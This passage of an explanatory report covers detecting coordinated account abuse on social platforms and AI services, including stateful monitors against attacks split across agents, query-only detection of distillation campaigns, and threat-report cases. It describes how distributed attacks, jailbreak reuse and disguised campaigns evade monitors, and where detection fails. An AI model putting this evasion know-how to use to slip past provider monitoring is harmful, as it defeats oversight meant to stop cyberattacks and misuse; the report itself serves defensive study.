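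| A and C | 2 | 2 ÷ (3 + 4 − 2) = 0.40 | no |
| A and D | 1 | 1 ÷ (3 + 2 − 1) = 0.25 | no |
| B and D, C and D | 1 | 1 ÷ (4 + 2 − 1) = 0.20 | no |
| Any pair with E | 0 | 0 | no |

The cluster is A, B and C. A and C are too different to link directly, but B connects them. Linking accounts indirectly helps detect large campaigns in which no two accounts do exactly the same jobs, but one chance link can also join an innocent group to a guilty one. E followed the same four shops as B and C, but hours later, so it matches no other account. The result also depends on the time window. With a 30-minute window, the similarity of A and B falls to 0.40, and only B and C remain in the cluster.

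In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. It covered Page likes, Instagram follows, app installs, photo uploads and logins. Facebook's security team checked random samples and confirmed at least 99% of the accounts in each category as malicious. Facebook's other detectors had missed at least 70% of the accounts in every category.

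This precision comes partly from ignoring small clusters. The security team set a minimum cluster size of 200 accounts because nearly every account in clusters above that size was malicious, so the results leave out smaller campaigns. Between 5% and 15% of the detected accounts came back and were caught again, in some cases because the attacker or the real owner had passed Facebook's test, such as a CAPTCHA.

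Attackers can evade SynchroTrap by spreading their actions over more time or more objects. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one object without triggering it, but the limit is extremely loose. For one-hour windows over a week, it equals the number of ways to choose 84 hours out of 168, or about 2 × 10^49 accounts. In practice, attackers are deterred by having to pay for extra IP addresses and deliver late to customers.

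### Signals that are harder to disguise

A patient attacker can change the timing of likes or follows but still has to deliver them. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) therefore ignores time and uses only a graph of who follows whom, or who reviewed what. When a seller uses one pool of accounts to serve many customers, they form a block with unusually many connections. FRAUDAR measures a group's density as the total weight of its internal connections divided by the number of accounts and targets in it. If every connection has a weight of 1, ten accounts that all follow the same ten customers have a density of 100 ÷ 20 = 5. A singer and a million fans have a density of only about 1, because each fan adds one connection and one account.

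Fraudar starts with the whole graph and removes the account or target that contributes least to the total weight. It repeats this until nothing is left, then returns the densest group that appeared along the way. Hooi and colleagues prove that this group is at least half as dense as the densest group in the graph.

Fraudsters often follow popular accounts to look normal. These connections lead out of the block, so they don't lower its density. Fraudar also gives connections to popular accounts less weight, using 1 ÷ log(number of followers + 5), so that celebrities don't dominate the results. Reducing the weight for very active followers would let fraudsters make each suspicious connection count for less by following more people.

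In a 2009 snapshot of Twitter with 41.7 million accounts, Fraudar found a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of all possible connections between the two groups present. Reviewers who didn't know which accounts came from the block judged 57% of its sampled followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended. The figure was 25% for outside accounts with similar follower counts and 12% for outside accounts chosen at random.

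The block is clearly suspicious, but 43% of its sampled followers didn't meet any of these criteria, so a platform couldn't fairly ban everyone in it. *Fraud Detection using Graph Topology and Temporal Spikes* (Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos, 2017) criticizes methods that maximize average density for including too many innocent accounts. Fraudar also tends to miss fraudulent blocks that are less dense than the densest normal ones.

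Another Facebook system uses information about an account's neighbors, because a spammer can control how many friend requests they send but not how many their friends send. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) calculates more than 20,000 features for each account from the people, groups, photos, devices and IP addresses connected to it, typically up to two steps away. One feature might be the average age of the friends' accounts. Features of the IP address used to register an account can reveal that somebody created a batch of accounts from that address.

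The system may schedule a new check when someone uses an account, and it checks older accounts less often. For each feature, it samples up to 50 neighbors and summarizes them with statistics such as averages and percentiles. A neural network then compresses the features into roughly a hundred numbers. Separate models use these numbers to score the account for each type of abuse, such as spam or scams. The network learns from over 30 million labels, mostly from older detectors, while the scoring models learn from 240,000 human labels, which are more accurate but expensive.

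Xu and colleagues estimate that the system reduced the number of abusive accounts on Facebook by 27% beyond what other defenses achieved. They got this figure by comparing the accounts the system acted on with an estimate of how many abusive accounts remained, so the figure depends on that estimate being right.

The system doesn't use an account's own features because a model can rely too heavily on one of them. An experimental spam model, for example, used whether an account had posted a link, which spammers often do, and ended up flagging almost everyone who had. Using only neighbors' features avoids this mistake but can count against people who share a network with abusers. Attackers can also control some of the neighbors by connecting their fake accounts to one another. In the first stage of training, accounts that Facebook had never acted against are labeled harmless, though some may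 be abusers it missed.

### Looking for the distorted total first

These systems all start with accounts and their connections. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, September 2026) proposes starting with the ratings instead. Fake reviews have to change a product's ratings to be useful, so the method first checks whether the ratings look distorted and only then examines which accounts left them.

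Suppose half of a product's ratings are normally four stars and half are five, but a new block of 30 reviews contains only fives. Half the ratings have moved by one star, so the block's distance from the usual pattern is 0.50. Blocks of honest reviews also differ from that pattern by chance, here by about 0.07 on average, so the method subtracts 0.07 and records 0.43 as evidence of distortion. A block that differs by less than the chance average gets a negative number. The method looks up who wrote the reviews only after these numbers are fixed. It then adds each block's number to the score of every account that took part, once per review. An honest reviewer who posts often should collect positive and negative numbers that roughly cancel, while an account that keeps appearing in distorted blocks builds up a high score.

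The method withholds identities at first to avoid circular reasoning. An analyst who already suspects a group may define abnormal activity as whatever that group does, which then makes the activity seem to confirm the suspicion. Finalizing the evidence before looking at names prevents this and lets an auditor check each step separately.

To test the method, Guo and colleagues took real Amazon reviews of selected products and, in a block of 30 for each product, changed six ratings to five stars. They assigned the changed reviews to invented accounts and varied how many each account had written. The AUC for separating these accounts from real reviewers rose from 0.500 with one review per account to 0.797 with 16. The ratings were the same in every version of the test, so the improvement came entirely from reusing accounts.

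Counting reviews did even better in this test, with an AUC of 0.998 at two reviews per account and 1.000 from four upward, because few real customers had reviewed so many of the selected products. The researchers then ran a stricter test in which each invented account had a twin with identical activity but unaltered ratings. Counting couldn't distinguish the twins, while the method reached an AUC of 0.744. This is better evidence that the method adds something, but its AUCs in both tests rely on comparing altered reviews with the originals, which a real platform wouldn't have.

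In a more realistic search through about 1.68 million accounts, an investigator using the method would have to inspect 5,144 accounts to find half of the planted ones, compared with 907 when ranking by activity alone. In another test, weak manipulation, with three ratings changed per block, brought the ratings closer to their usual pattern. The AUC fell to 0.182, meaning that the method usually ranked the manipulators as less suspicious than their twins. Changing nine ratings per block raised the AUC to 0.838.

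### Groups with ordinary reasons to act together

Harmless people also do the same things at the same times. Fans follow a band's new account within minutes of an announcement, and activists work through a shared list of Pages to support. If two activists open new accounts and follow the same four groups within an hour, their similarity is 1.00, the same as B and C in the example. If two fans have each followed 20 accounts and three of the follows match, their similarity is only 3 ÷ 37, or 0.08. Platforms are therefore most likely to mistake accounts for coordinated ones when they are new or used for only one purpose.

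If accounts are matched by logins from the same IP address, colleagues who log in at the office at nine every weekday match perfectly, and a large office would exceed the 200-account minimum. SynchroTrap's sampled login accounts were all malicious, so Facebook's settings must have excluded most groups like this, but those settings are confidential.

Guo and colleagues tested a similar situation with invented teams that repeatedly reviewed the same products without distorting the ratings. A score based on repeated joint activity identified the teams perfectly (AUC 1.000), while the aggregate method did no better than chance (AUC 0.500). The researchers count the second result as a failure because the teams were coordinated, but it is the right result for a platform that wants to leave harmless groups alone. Adding the two scores found more of the coordinated accounts in a mixed population,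 but it would also make harmless teams look suspicious again.

A detector can also misidentify who is responsible for coordination that it correctly detects. In 13 of the 22 CopyCatch clusters that Facebook investigated, malicious browser extensions had generated the likes. Facebook's standard response was to remove some of an account's recent likes and block it from liking Pages for a month, which also punished people whose browsers had been hijacked. Reviewers classified only 29% of the accounts SynchroTrap caught installing malicious apps as fake, and attributed another 64% to malware or social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). Facebook responded more carefully to SynchroTrap's detections, canceling only the actions that matched those of other accounts in the cluster.

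### What carries over to AI services

An AI provider could use SynchroTrap's record format almost unchanged, with a payment card, device or IP address as the shared object. These links don't depend on what anyone wrote, so they could help detect misuse split into requests that each look innocent. The attacker Sun and colleagues describe succeeded partly because the provider couldn't connect the identities involved, and a shared card might connect them.

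A shared card or IP address is weaker evidence of coordination when more accounts share it. Three accounts that use one card form three pairs. Cao and colleagues found IP addresses with more than 100,000 active Facebook users in a day, and 100,000 accounts form about five billion pairs. Fraudar's formula would give a connection to the card only about 5.5 times as much weight as a connection to such an address. A provider would need to reduce the weight of widely shared addresses much more steeply, or require a second matching signal before linking two accounts.

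Payment cards are harder to replace than IP addresses, but they can also mislead. A company may pay for hundreds of employees with one card, a reseller may put unrelated customers behind one payment account, and free users may have no card on file. Accounts with no visible link may still be coordinated, since Liu and colleagues note that fraudsters buy large pools of accounts and dedicated IP addresses. Some of the malicious traffic SynchroTrap detected came from cloud servers, but using one is weaker evidence against AI customers, many of whom run ordinary software on them.

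AI services differ from social platforms mainly in having no equivalent of a public like or follow. Fake likes have to appear on the customer's Page, where the platform can count them, but someone misusing a chatbot needs only its answers. CopyCatch and Fraudar therefore lack their main input. Deep Entity Classification lacks the friends and public groups that supplied many of its features, which leaves mostly shared devices, networks, payments and workplaces. A few hundred harmful requests among millions may also be too few to noticeably change the totals used by the aggregate method.

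Prompts could replace the public target, but SynchroTrap requires an exact match, and an attacker can word the same request differently in each account. The provider then has to decide how similar two prompts must be to count as a match, and prompts from students doing the same homework may be similar enough. Prompts are also private, which makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Hooi and colleagues could check Fraudar's results against public profiles and tweets, but researchers can't check a provider's clusters this way unless the provider gives them access.

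Misuse is also probably much rarer on AI services than on social networks. Xu and colleagues estimate that about 5% of Facebook's monthly active users are abusive accounts. If misuse were that common in the earlier session example, about 98% of the classifier's flags would be correct, instead of less than 1%.

AI campaigns can also be much smaller. SynchroTrap's 200-account minimum would exclude someone who splits one dangerous request across ten accounts. Lowering the minimum to ten would also flag small offices and study groups, so a provider would need evidence of harm, such as classifier scores, as well as evidence that the accounts are connected.

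## Detecting AI misuse spread across many accounts

When accounts share no payment card, device or network address, a provider can still compare what they ask for. Two 2026 studies tested how well this works. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues group similar requests from different accounts as they arrive and refuse those that look like parts of a cyberattack. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar searches a week of requests to find groups of accounts that are copying a model's abilities. Both studies respond to real cases. In one, an espionage operation split its work into innocent-looking tasks. In the other, copying campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

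### A monitor that remembers other accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues call their system an online stateful monitor. It is online because it works while requests arrive, and stateful because it remembers earlier ones. It handles each new request in these steps:

1. An ordinary monitor, here the small language model GPT-4.1 mini, reads the request with the conversation so far and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
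2. The system turns the conversation into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. It compares the embedding with the center of each existing cluster of conversations. If the nearest center is close enough, the conversation joins that cluster and the center shifts slightly toward it. Otherwise the conversation starts a new cluster.
4. The cluster stores suspicious conversations from any account, without duplicates, and ranks them by score.
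5. The system escalates the request if its own score is high but not high enough for refusal, or if the cluster has collected enough suspicious conversations from other sessions.
6. A second monitor, also a language model, reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious conversations and decides whether to allow it.

The system decides whether to escalate a cluster by applying the top-k rule to the whole cluster instead of to one account. Suppose the provider refuses requests that score 0.80 or higher, and the system escalates a cluster once its three highest scores are each above 0.50 and add up to at least 1.80. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.62, 0.58 and 0.66. The provider wouldn't refuse any of these requests alone, but their scores add up to 1.86, so the system escalates the cluster. When a fourth account sends a similar request, the second monitor reads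 all four conversations together.

The second monitor is instructed to treat agreement between separate sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one. It is also instructed to use the suspicion scores only as hints, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions software vulnerabilities or bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws).

The system stays fast because it compares each new conversation with existing clusters. Reclustering all stored conversations, as Anthropic's usage-analysis tool Clio does, would take far too long to do for every request. Comparing every pair among a million stored conversations would take about 500 billion comparisons. If those conversations are already in 10,000 clusters, placing a new one takes only 10,000. The second monitor is slower, but it runs on so few requests that about 99% of traffic saw almost no extra delay.

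### What the stateful monitor caught

The researchers first built an attack that ordinary monitors would usually miss. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, acted as supervisor and divided hacking exercises among agents running the stronger GPT-5.2, each of which saw only its own part. gpt-oss-120b solved none of the ten hard exercises alone, but 37–40% of them with the agents. An ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack that split a task within a single conversation, but only about 20% of attacks distributed across agents. It also took more than twice as many actions to notice some of the distributed attacks, and by then the agents could have completed most of the break-in.

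To test the stateful monitor, the researchers hid these attacks among recordings of harmless coding and web-browsing agents. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the campaign's harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
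| 100 | Stateful, strict setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary, strict setting | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor, which remembers other accounts, does better at every setting than a monitor that doesn't. The gain is clearest at the looser setting, where it catches the same share of campaigns with fewer than half as many wrong refusals. At the strict setting, it catches about 11 percentage points more of the campaigns, or about five more of the 50 attack tasks tested. The researchers repeated the test five times with different harmless traffic.

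The stateful monitor also caught attacks sooner. In the researchers' comparison, a near-worst-case measure of delay fell about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Part of this improvement comes from catching more campaigns, because a missed campaign counts as running to its end, and the ordinary monitor caught only 68.3% of campaigns.

One refusal is enough for a campaign to count as caught, so a caught campaign may still have done some of its work. The monitor also doesn't list the accounts involved. All the attacks came from one program, and many of the harmless recordings came from agents working on standard test problems. A provider's real customers would include security researchers and people debugging network tools, whose conversations could easily fall into the same clusters as an attack.

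### At a million conversations a day

A 1.47% false positive rate would mean 14,700 wrong refusals for every million harmless conversations. If the provider sent those conversations to human reviewers instead of refusing them, reviewing each for five minutes would take 1,225 hours, or about 150 eight-hour workdays.

The monitor would probably catch very few campaigns relative to the number of conversations it wrongly refuses. At the earlier rate of 1 harmful session in 100,000, a million conversations a day would include ten harmful ones, or two campaigns if each uses five conversations. With 65.8% recall, the monitor would catch an average of 1.3 campaigns a day and wrongly refuse about 11,000 conversations for each one it catches. An ordinary monitor with the same false positive rate would catch 1.1 campaigns a day, so the stateful monitor would catch about one extra campaign every five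 days.

Even this is optimistic, because recall at a given false positive rate fell when harmless traffic grew from 10 to 100 times the harmful traffic, and here it would be 100,000 times as large. For half the refusals to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.001%, roughly 1,500 times lower than in the test.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say their monitor works best when a provider can filter traffic first. Suppose a classifier that needs little compute removed 99% of the harmless conversations and kept every harmful one. The monitor would wrongly refuse 147 conversations a day if its false positive rate stayed the same. That rate would probably rise, however, because the remaining harmless conversations would be the ones that look most like attacks.

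### Reused jailbreaks

Six people then spent two months trying to get past the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names, and they could see the suspicion scores and which cluster each request joined. Their attempts exposed two weaknesses. Related requests could end up in neighboring clusters, which delayed review, and ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory too long, which caused false positives. The researchers changed the design to compare each request with several related clusters and to keep only the most suspicious evidence.

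The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which the testers split up a task within one conversation and 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which they tried to mislead the second monitor directly.

The exercise also showed that the monitor could catch ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to do. People developing a jailbreak tend to reuse variants of the same prompt, even when they switch accounts. These variants fall in the same cluster, so the second monitor receives several attempts at once. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related text from other sessions accumulated. More text from the same conversation raised the flag rate only for the first few thousand tokens.

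Looking for repetition could be useful because a provider can do it without knowing which accounts belong together. But six people making 100,000 attempts leave much denser traces than six jailbreakers would among millions of customers. The results also don't show how often the monitor would flag harmless users who share prompt templates.

Attackers who adapt can still weaken detection. The researchers say someone who works hard enough to disguise a task, or who has a strong jailbreak, can hide evidence and complete part of the task.

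Sun and colleagues tested an adapted version of the monitor on their 91 programming tasks. Within their limits on wrong refusals, it blocked nothing, and every attack succeeded. Its score separated requests for the relevant pieces of code from unrelated traffic very well (AUC 0.97), but couldn't distinguish an attacker's requests from honest requests for the same code (AUC 0.50). The original monitor reads an agent's whole conversation, which can contain clues that a single request for code doesn't. The two results are therefore compatible, because clustering depends on attacks leaving traces that ordinary work doesn't.

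### Searching for accounts that move together

Khilar studies a different kind of misuse, distillation, in which someone trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Companies often do this with their own models, but many providers forbid customers from doing it to build a competitor. Each prompt can be harmless, such as a math problem, so a harm classifier has nothing to detect. Khilar also assumes that the attacker has removed every network, device and payment link between accounts, which leaves only the requests to analyze.

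The test data come from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each anonymized IP address as an account and planted campaigns of 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 prompts a week. Each account was about as active as an ordinary user, so message volume didn't reveal it.

The monitor summarizes the topics each account asked about and measures how they differ from the previous four weeks of traffic. It then looks for a group of accounts whose topics differ in the same way, and scores how unusual that group is. The score is high when the group concentrates on a broad topic without sending many near-copies of the same prompt. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds almost all scores from past weeks without a known campaign.

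Finding the right group was difficult because one very unusual user can outweigh several who are only slightly unusual. Suppose account A asks about math somewhat more than usual (a deviation of 0.9) and account B slightly more (0.3). Account C belongs to someone studying for a chemistry exam, who asks about chemistry much more than usual (2.0). The original monitor effectively weights each account by the square of its deviation. C gets 4.0 while A and B together get only 0.9, so the monitor picks C.

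Khilar's improved version, called hollowed selection, compares only the direction of each deviation, not its size, and ignores each account's match with itself. A and B then match each other perfectly, and C matches no other account. A third version, multi-outlier selection, examines up to 20 candidate groups and keeps the highest score.

### The benign-coordination barrier

Any monitor that looks for coordinated accounts will find some every week, including harmless groups such as students with the same homework or a company running one script from several accounts. Each group gets a score for how unusual it looks, and a campaign stands out only if it scores higher than every harmless group. Khilar calls the score a campaign must exceed the "benign-coordination barrier". If the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the barrier is the score that the highest-scoring harmless group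 exceeds in only 1% of weeks.

In one test with 1,000 accounts, the top group in a typical harmless population scored 1.21, but 1% of harmless populations had a group that scored above 3.16. A campaign that scored 2.5 would therefore be much more distinctive than the typical top harmless group but would not cause an alarm.

The barrier depends only on harmless traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign, but needs to do so repeatedly. Khilar measured coordination by comparing real weeks with copies in which the requests had been shuffled among accounts. The strongest pattern of accounts moving together was 1.14 times as strong as in the shuffled copies during the weeks used for development, and 2.22 times as strong in later weeks from the same service.

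Some campaigns can't be separated from harmless users at all. Suppose a school class appears in one week out of five, and its requests are statistically identical to those of a campaign. A monitor that sees only requests must raise an alarm equally often for both. If it caught the campaign half the time, the class alone would cause false alarms in 10% of all weeks. To keep false alarms to 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. Khilar's law-matching result states this in general:

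chance of catching the campaign ≤ α ÷ π

Here α is the share of harmless weeks in which the provider accepts a false alarm, and π is the share of weeks in which the matching harmless group appears. The limit applies to every test based on the requests, so a better classifier doesn't help. The provider needs other information that differs between the harmless group and the campaign, such as who pays for the accounts. The limit is looser when the harmless group is rare. If the group appears in one week out of 50, the monitor could catch the campaign up to half the time.

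If the campaign differs even slightly from harmless traffic, the provider can eventually detect it by adding up evidence from many weeks. For the best possible test, the average time is approximately:

weeks needed = ln(1/α) ÷ D

In this formula, α is the accepted chance that the whole test raises a false alarm. D is the average evidence that one week of the campaign adds to the running log-likelihood ratio, the same kind of total used earlier to judge a single account. For α = 1%, the total must reach ln(100), or about 4.6.

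Suppose the only evidence is whether a weekly alarm goes off. It goes off in 1% of harmless weeks and 21% of campaign weeks. An alarm adds ln(0.21 ÷ 0.01), or 3.04, and a quiet week subtracts 0.23. A campaign week therefore adds an average of:

D = 0.21 × 3.04 − 0.79 × 0.23 = 0.46

The provider needs about 4.6 ÷ 0.46 = 10 weeks. Weaker evidence makes the wait much longer:

| Alarm goes off in this share of campaign weeks | D | Average weeks needed |
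|---|---|---|
| 86% | 3.56 | 1.3 |
| 21% | 0.46 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 112 |

The provider could in theory detect a campaign that triggers the alarm in 5% of weeks, but the campaign could run for two years before that happens. The formula assumes that weeks are independent, that the campaign continues unchanged, and that the provider knows the alarm rates with and without a campaign. In practice, the provider doesn't know how often an unknown campaign would trigger the alarm.

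Khilar also tried a practical test that doesn't need this information and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. It took three weeks to detect even an obvious campaign, because it limits how much evidence any one week can add. Acting on the first weekly alarm caught the same campaign in one week, but this approach also raised at least one false alarm in about a quarter of harmless 16-week runs.

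### What the query-only monitor caught

Khilar developed the monitor on 24 weeks of traffic, then froze its design and ran it once on 17 later weeks. The simple campaigns in the table below sent math problems from a public set and did not imitate ordinary users. The benchmarking groups are harmless customers who use several accounts to test the model on a standard set of math problems.

| Result in 17 held-out weeks | Original version | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
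|---|---|---|---|
| Simple campaigns caught | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Random real prompts flagged | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Benchmarking from 10 accounts flagged | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Benchmarking from 3 accounts flagged | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| False alarms in ordinary traffic | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The monitor caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of these weeks. Monitors that judge each account separately caught at most 1% of such campaigns in the development weeks. Fraudar, adapted to connect accounts with topics instead of followers, did no better. When the monitor's original version raised an alarm in the development weeks, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. An investigator would have good leads but would still have to find most of the campaign.

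The detection rate depended heavily on the campaign's topic. In the development weeks, the original version caught 93% of campaigns built from math problems, 62% of those built from programming tasks, and 1% of those that used a broad mixture of instructions. A campaign to copy a model's general abilities could therefore go unnoticed even if its operators don't try to hide it.

The benchmarking results are a serious problem for enforcement. In the development weeks, harmless groups running the math benchmark from 3 or 10 accounts set off the original version of the monitor in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as the distillation campaigns did. Groups running a benchmark that covered many subjects set it off in only 2–7% of weeks. Khilar designed the score to recognize sets of machine-written questions, but the monitor caught campaigns that used human-written math questions more often (94%)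 than those that used machine-written ones (79%). The monitor detects several accounts concentrating on a topic unusual for the service, whatever their reason.

Hollowed selection is less likely to flag very small benchmarking groups, but it flagged every group of ten. A provider could ask customers to register their benchmarking accounts in advance, or have someone contact customers before it bans them. The low false alarm rate in the table excludes these groups, so the rate would be higher for a service with many customers who test models.

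Attackers who adapt make all three versions less effective, and in some tests almost useless. Evading detection also reduced what attackers gained in Khilar's main experiment, which trained a model on the answers each campaign would collect. Campaigns that evaded every detector improved the model's score on a math test by at most 4.4 percentage points, compared with 10.4 for a simple campaign of the same size. But 4.4 points is only about 18 questions out of 400, and the experiment used one very small model. Models that already had the skill gained about as much from disguised campaigns as from simple ones.

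The small number of weeks also limits what we can conclude from the results. In the development tests, hollowed selection raised no false alarms in 960 samples of traffic. If the samples were independent, this would mean a false alarm rate below about 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, and samples from the same week share the same trends. Counting weeks instead of samples raises the upper limit to about 12%. The 17 later weeks are better evidence because Khilar made no design choices based on them, but 17 weeks is also a small sample.

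Setting the threshold was also difficult. A threshold based only on early weeks caused false alarms in 12% of later weeks, against a target of 1%. Shuffling requests or accounts to create artificial harmless weeks also fails, because it removes the homework groups and shared scripts that the monitor must not flag. Khilar got much closer to the target by comparing each week with whole past weeks, but false alarms in the held-out test were still nearly twice as common as intended.

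### When the campaign is a small share of accounts

In most of Khilar's tests, the campaign's 50 accounts made up 14–50% of the population. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, they would make up 0.05%. To see what happens as campaigns become rarer, Khilar kept the campaign the same size and added more harmless accounts from other weeks. These are the results for the original version:

| Accounts in the population | Campaign's share | Campaigns caught |
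|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% |

These figures use idealized thresholds that Khilar set using the harmless test data, which a provider couldn't do. With thresholds that a provider could set in advance, Khilar found no detector that worked reliably when the campaign made up 2.5% of accounts or less. Every detector either missed too many campaigns or raised too many false alarms.

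The monitor failed as the population grew because it picked out the wrong accounts. With more harmless users, there were more harmless groups for it to find first. The campaign itself didn't become less unusual. When Khilar gave the scoring system the campaign's 50 accounts, the group scored above the threshold at every population size.

Multi-outlier selection, which examines several candidate groups, mostly solved this search problem. It caught 93–100% of simple campaigns in populations of up to 10,000 accounts, again with idealized thresholds. With realistic thresholds, its false alarm rate was at least 5%. The large test populations were also probably easier than real ones because they combined accounts from different weeks, so fewer harmless groups were acting at the same time. Khilar estimates that this version would flag about 160 harmless accounts a week on a service with 100,000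 accounts, more than three times the number of accounts in the campaign. That estimate is based on the false alarm rate in real weeks, which had at most 469 accounts.

An earlier study appears to contradict these results. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, detected many campaigns that made up only a small part of traffic. Their detector compares a batch of 1,500 incoming requests with past harmless requests. It uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

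MMD² = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the old batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both batches contain the same mix of requests, the result is close to zero. The detector caught 59.0% of attacks when they made up 5% of the requests in a batch, 93.7% at 10%, and all of them at 25% or more. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless batches.

Khilar ran the same kind of test on real weekly traffic and got false alarms in 11.6% of cases, against a target of 1%. The different test data probably explain much of the gap. Liu, Guo and Dong randomly split each set of harmless requests into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing, so the two parts differed only by chance. In real traffic, topics change from week to week even when nobody is attacking. The MMD test also flags a whole batch without identifying which accounts are responsible.

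### How the test conditions differ

Khilar's traffic is more realistic than the fixed collection of recordings that the stateful monitor's tests use as harmless traffic, because it includes real people's changing interests. However, it comes from a consumer chat service, while large distillation campaigns also use APIs. IP addresses are only a rough substitute for accounts. The stateful monitor's tests are closer to real agent use.

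Attacks are much more common in all these tests than misuse probably is in practice. The same is true of *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a collection of test conversations with 109 attack messages spread over about 1,100 sessions.

| Test | What the share refers to | Attack share |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | Conversations | About 9% or 1% |
| Khilar, most tests | Accounts | 14–50% |
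| Khilar, largest population | Accounts | 0.5% |
| Liu, Guo and Dong | Requests in an attacked batch | 5–100% |
| *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* | Attack messages relative to sessions | About 10% |
| Illustrative misuse rate used earlier | Sessions | 0.001% |

The error rates also measure different things. The stateful monitor's 1.47% is a share of conversations, so the number of mistakes grows with traffic. Khilar's rates are shares of weekly checks on a group of accounts. When each check covered all 260–469 accounts active that week, the false alarm rate was 0.5% for hollowed selection and 2.5% for multi-outlier selection. With one check a week, a provider of that size would get a false alarm about once every four years from the first method and slightly more than once a year from the second, although each alarm could name several harmless accounts. The weekly monitor creates far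 less work for reviewers, but an attacker may have finished before it runs. That delay is more acceptable for distillation, which needs thousands of answers, than for a cyberattack that can succeed within a day.

### Starting from a few known accounts

The query-only monitor is much more useful when the provider already knows some of the accounts in a campaign. Khilar gave it 15 of a campaign's 50 accounts and had it add the 50 accounts whose topics differed from normal in the way most similar to those 15. This recovered 96–100% of the whole campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. A shared payment card or device could identify the first 15, and comparing requests could then find others without that link.

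This result is also idealized because the thresholds were set on the test data and the monitor was given the campaign's size. Only 35 of the campaign's accounts were still missing, so if all 50 added accounts were new, at least 15 of them were harmless. A real investigator wouldn't know when to stop adding accounts, so the list would justify further investigation but not a mass ban.

Khilar also proposes an experiment in which the provider slows a suspicious group's service in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether other accounts take over its work. Because the weeks are random, ordinary changes in traffic are unlikely to match the schedule. In simulations where the provider had identified about half of a campaign, the experiment detected every campaign that moved its work to other accounts. Campaigns that didn't move it lost 40% of their output.

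The experiment takes 12 weeks and slows the service for any legitimate customers in the group. It also can't show why the work moved. In 82–98% of simulations, the test flagged a harmless team whose software automatically switches to spare accounts, so the provider would still have to find out who was using the accounts.

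## What AI companies' threat reports show about detection

Researchers planted the campaigns in those experiments, so they knew what a monitor should find. Evidence about real campaigns comes mostly from threat reports, in which AI companies describe operations they have shut down. The case studies in these reports usually cover who ran the operation, what they used the model for and how the company responded, but seldom how the company first noticed the operation.

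Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes 44 operations, counting each AI lab accused of copying Claude as one.

### What exposed each operation

The table sorts these operations, and several from other reports, by the first signal that the company gives.

| First signal | Anthropic, September 2026 | Other reports |
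|---|---|---|
| Classifier flag | 1 (a grant application for virus research) | – |
| Detection of an unspecified kind | 2 (a Malaysian election platform, Russian state media) | The 2025 espionage campaign; a campaign to copy Gemini |
| Account or payment link | 0 | – |
| Investigator's search | 9 (five influence operations, four weapons programs) | – |
| Outside tip or evidence | 2 (operations in the Central African Republic and Kenya) | HONESTCUE malware |
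| Not stated | 30 | Three campaigns to copy Claude, February 2026 |

The 30 unexplained cases include all six cyber operations and all ten surveillance operations.

Classifiers probably contributed to more than one case, because an investigator's search can start from a flag. For example, Anthropic credits an internal investigation with finding a China-based researcher who was building targeting software for electronic warfare, but content flagged by its safeguards helped connect the researcher to Chinese military institutions. Account links were also useful, despite their count of zero, because in several cases they led investigators to the rest of an operation after something else had exposed one account.

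### From one blocked request to a network

One of the best-documented cases began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Although the classifier blocked every related exchange, Anthropic still investigated, partly because the application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military research institute.

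The investigation led to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider doesn't keep prompts and responses after processing them. But the developers also used Claude to build the platform, through resellers and fake accounts that didn't have zero data retention. In those conversations, they discussed academic customers who disliked the classifier's blocks. They also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

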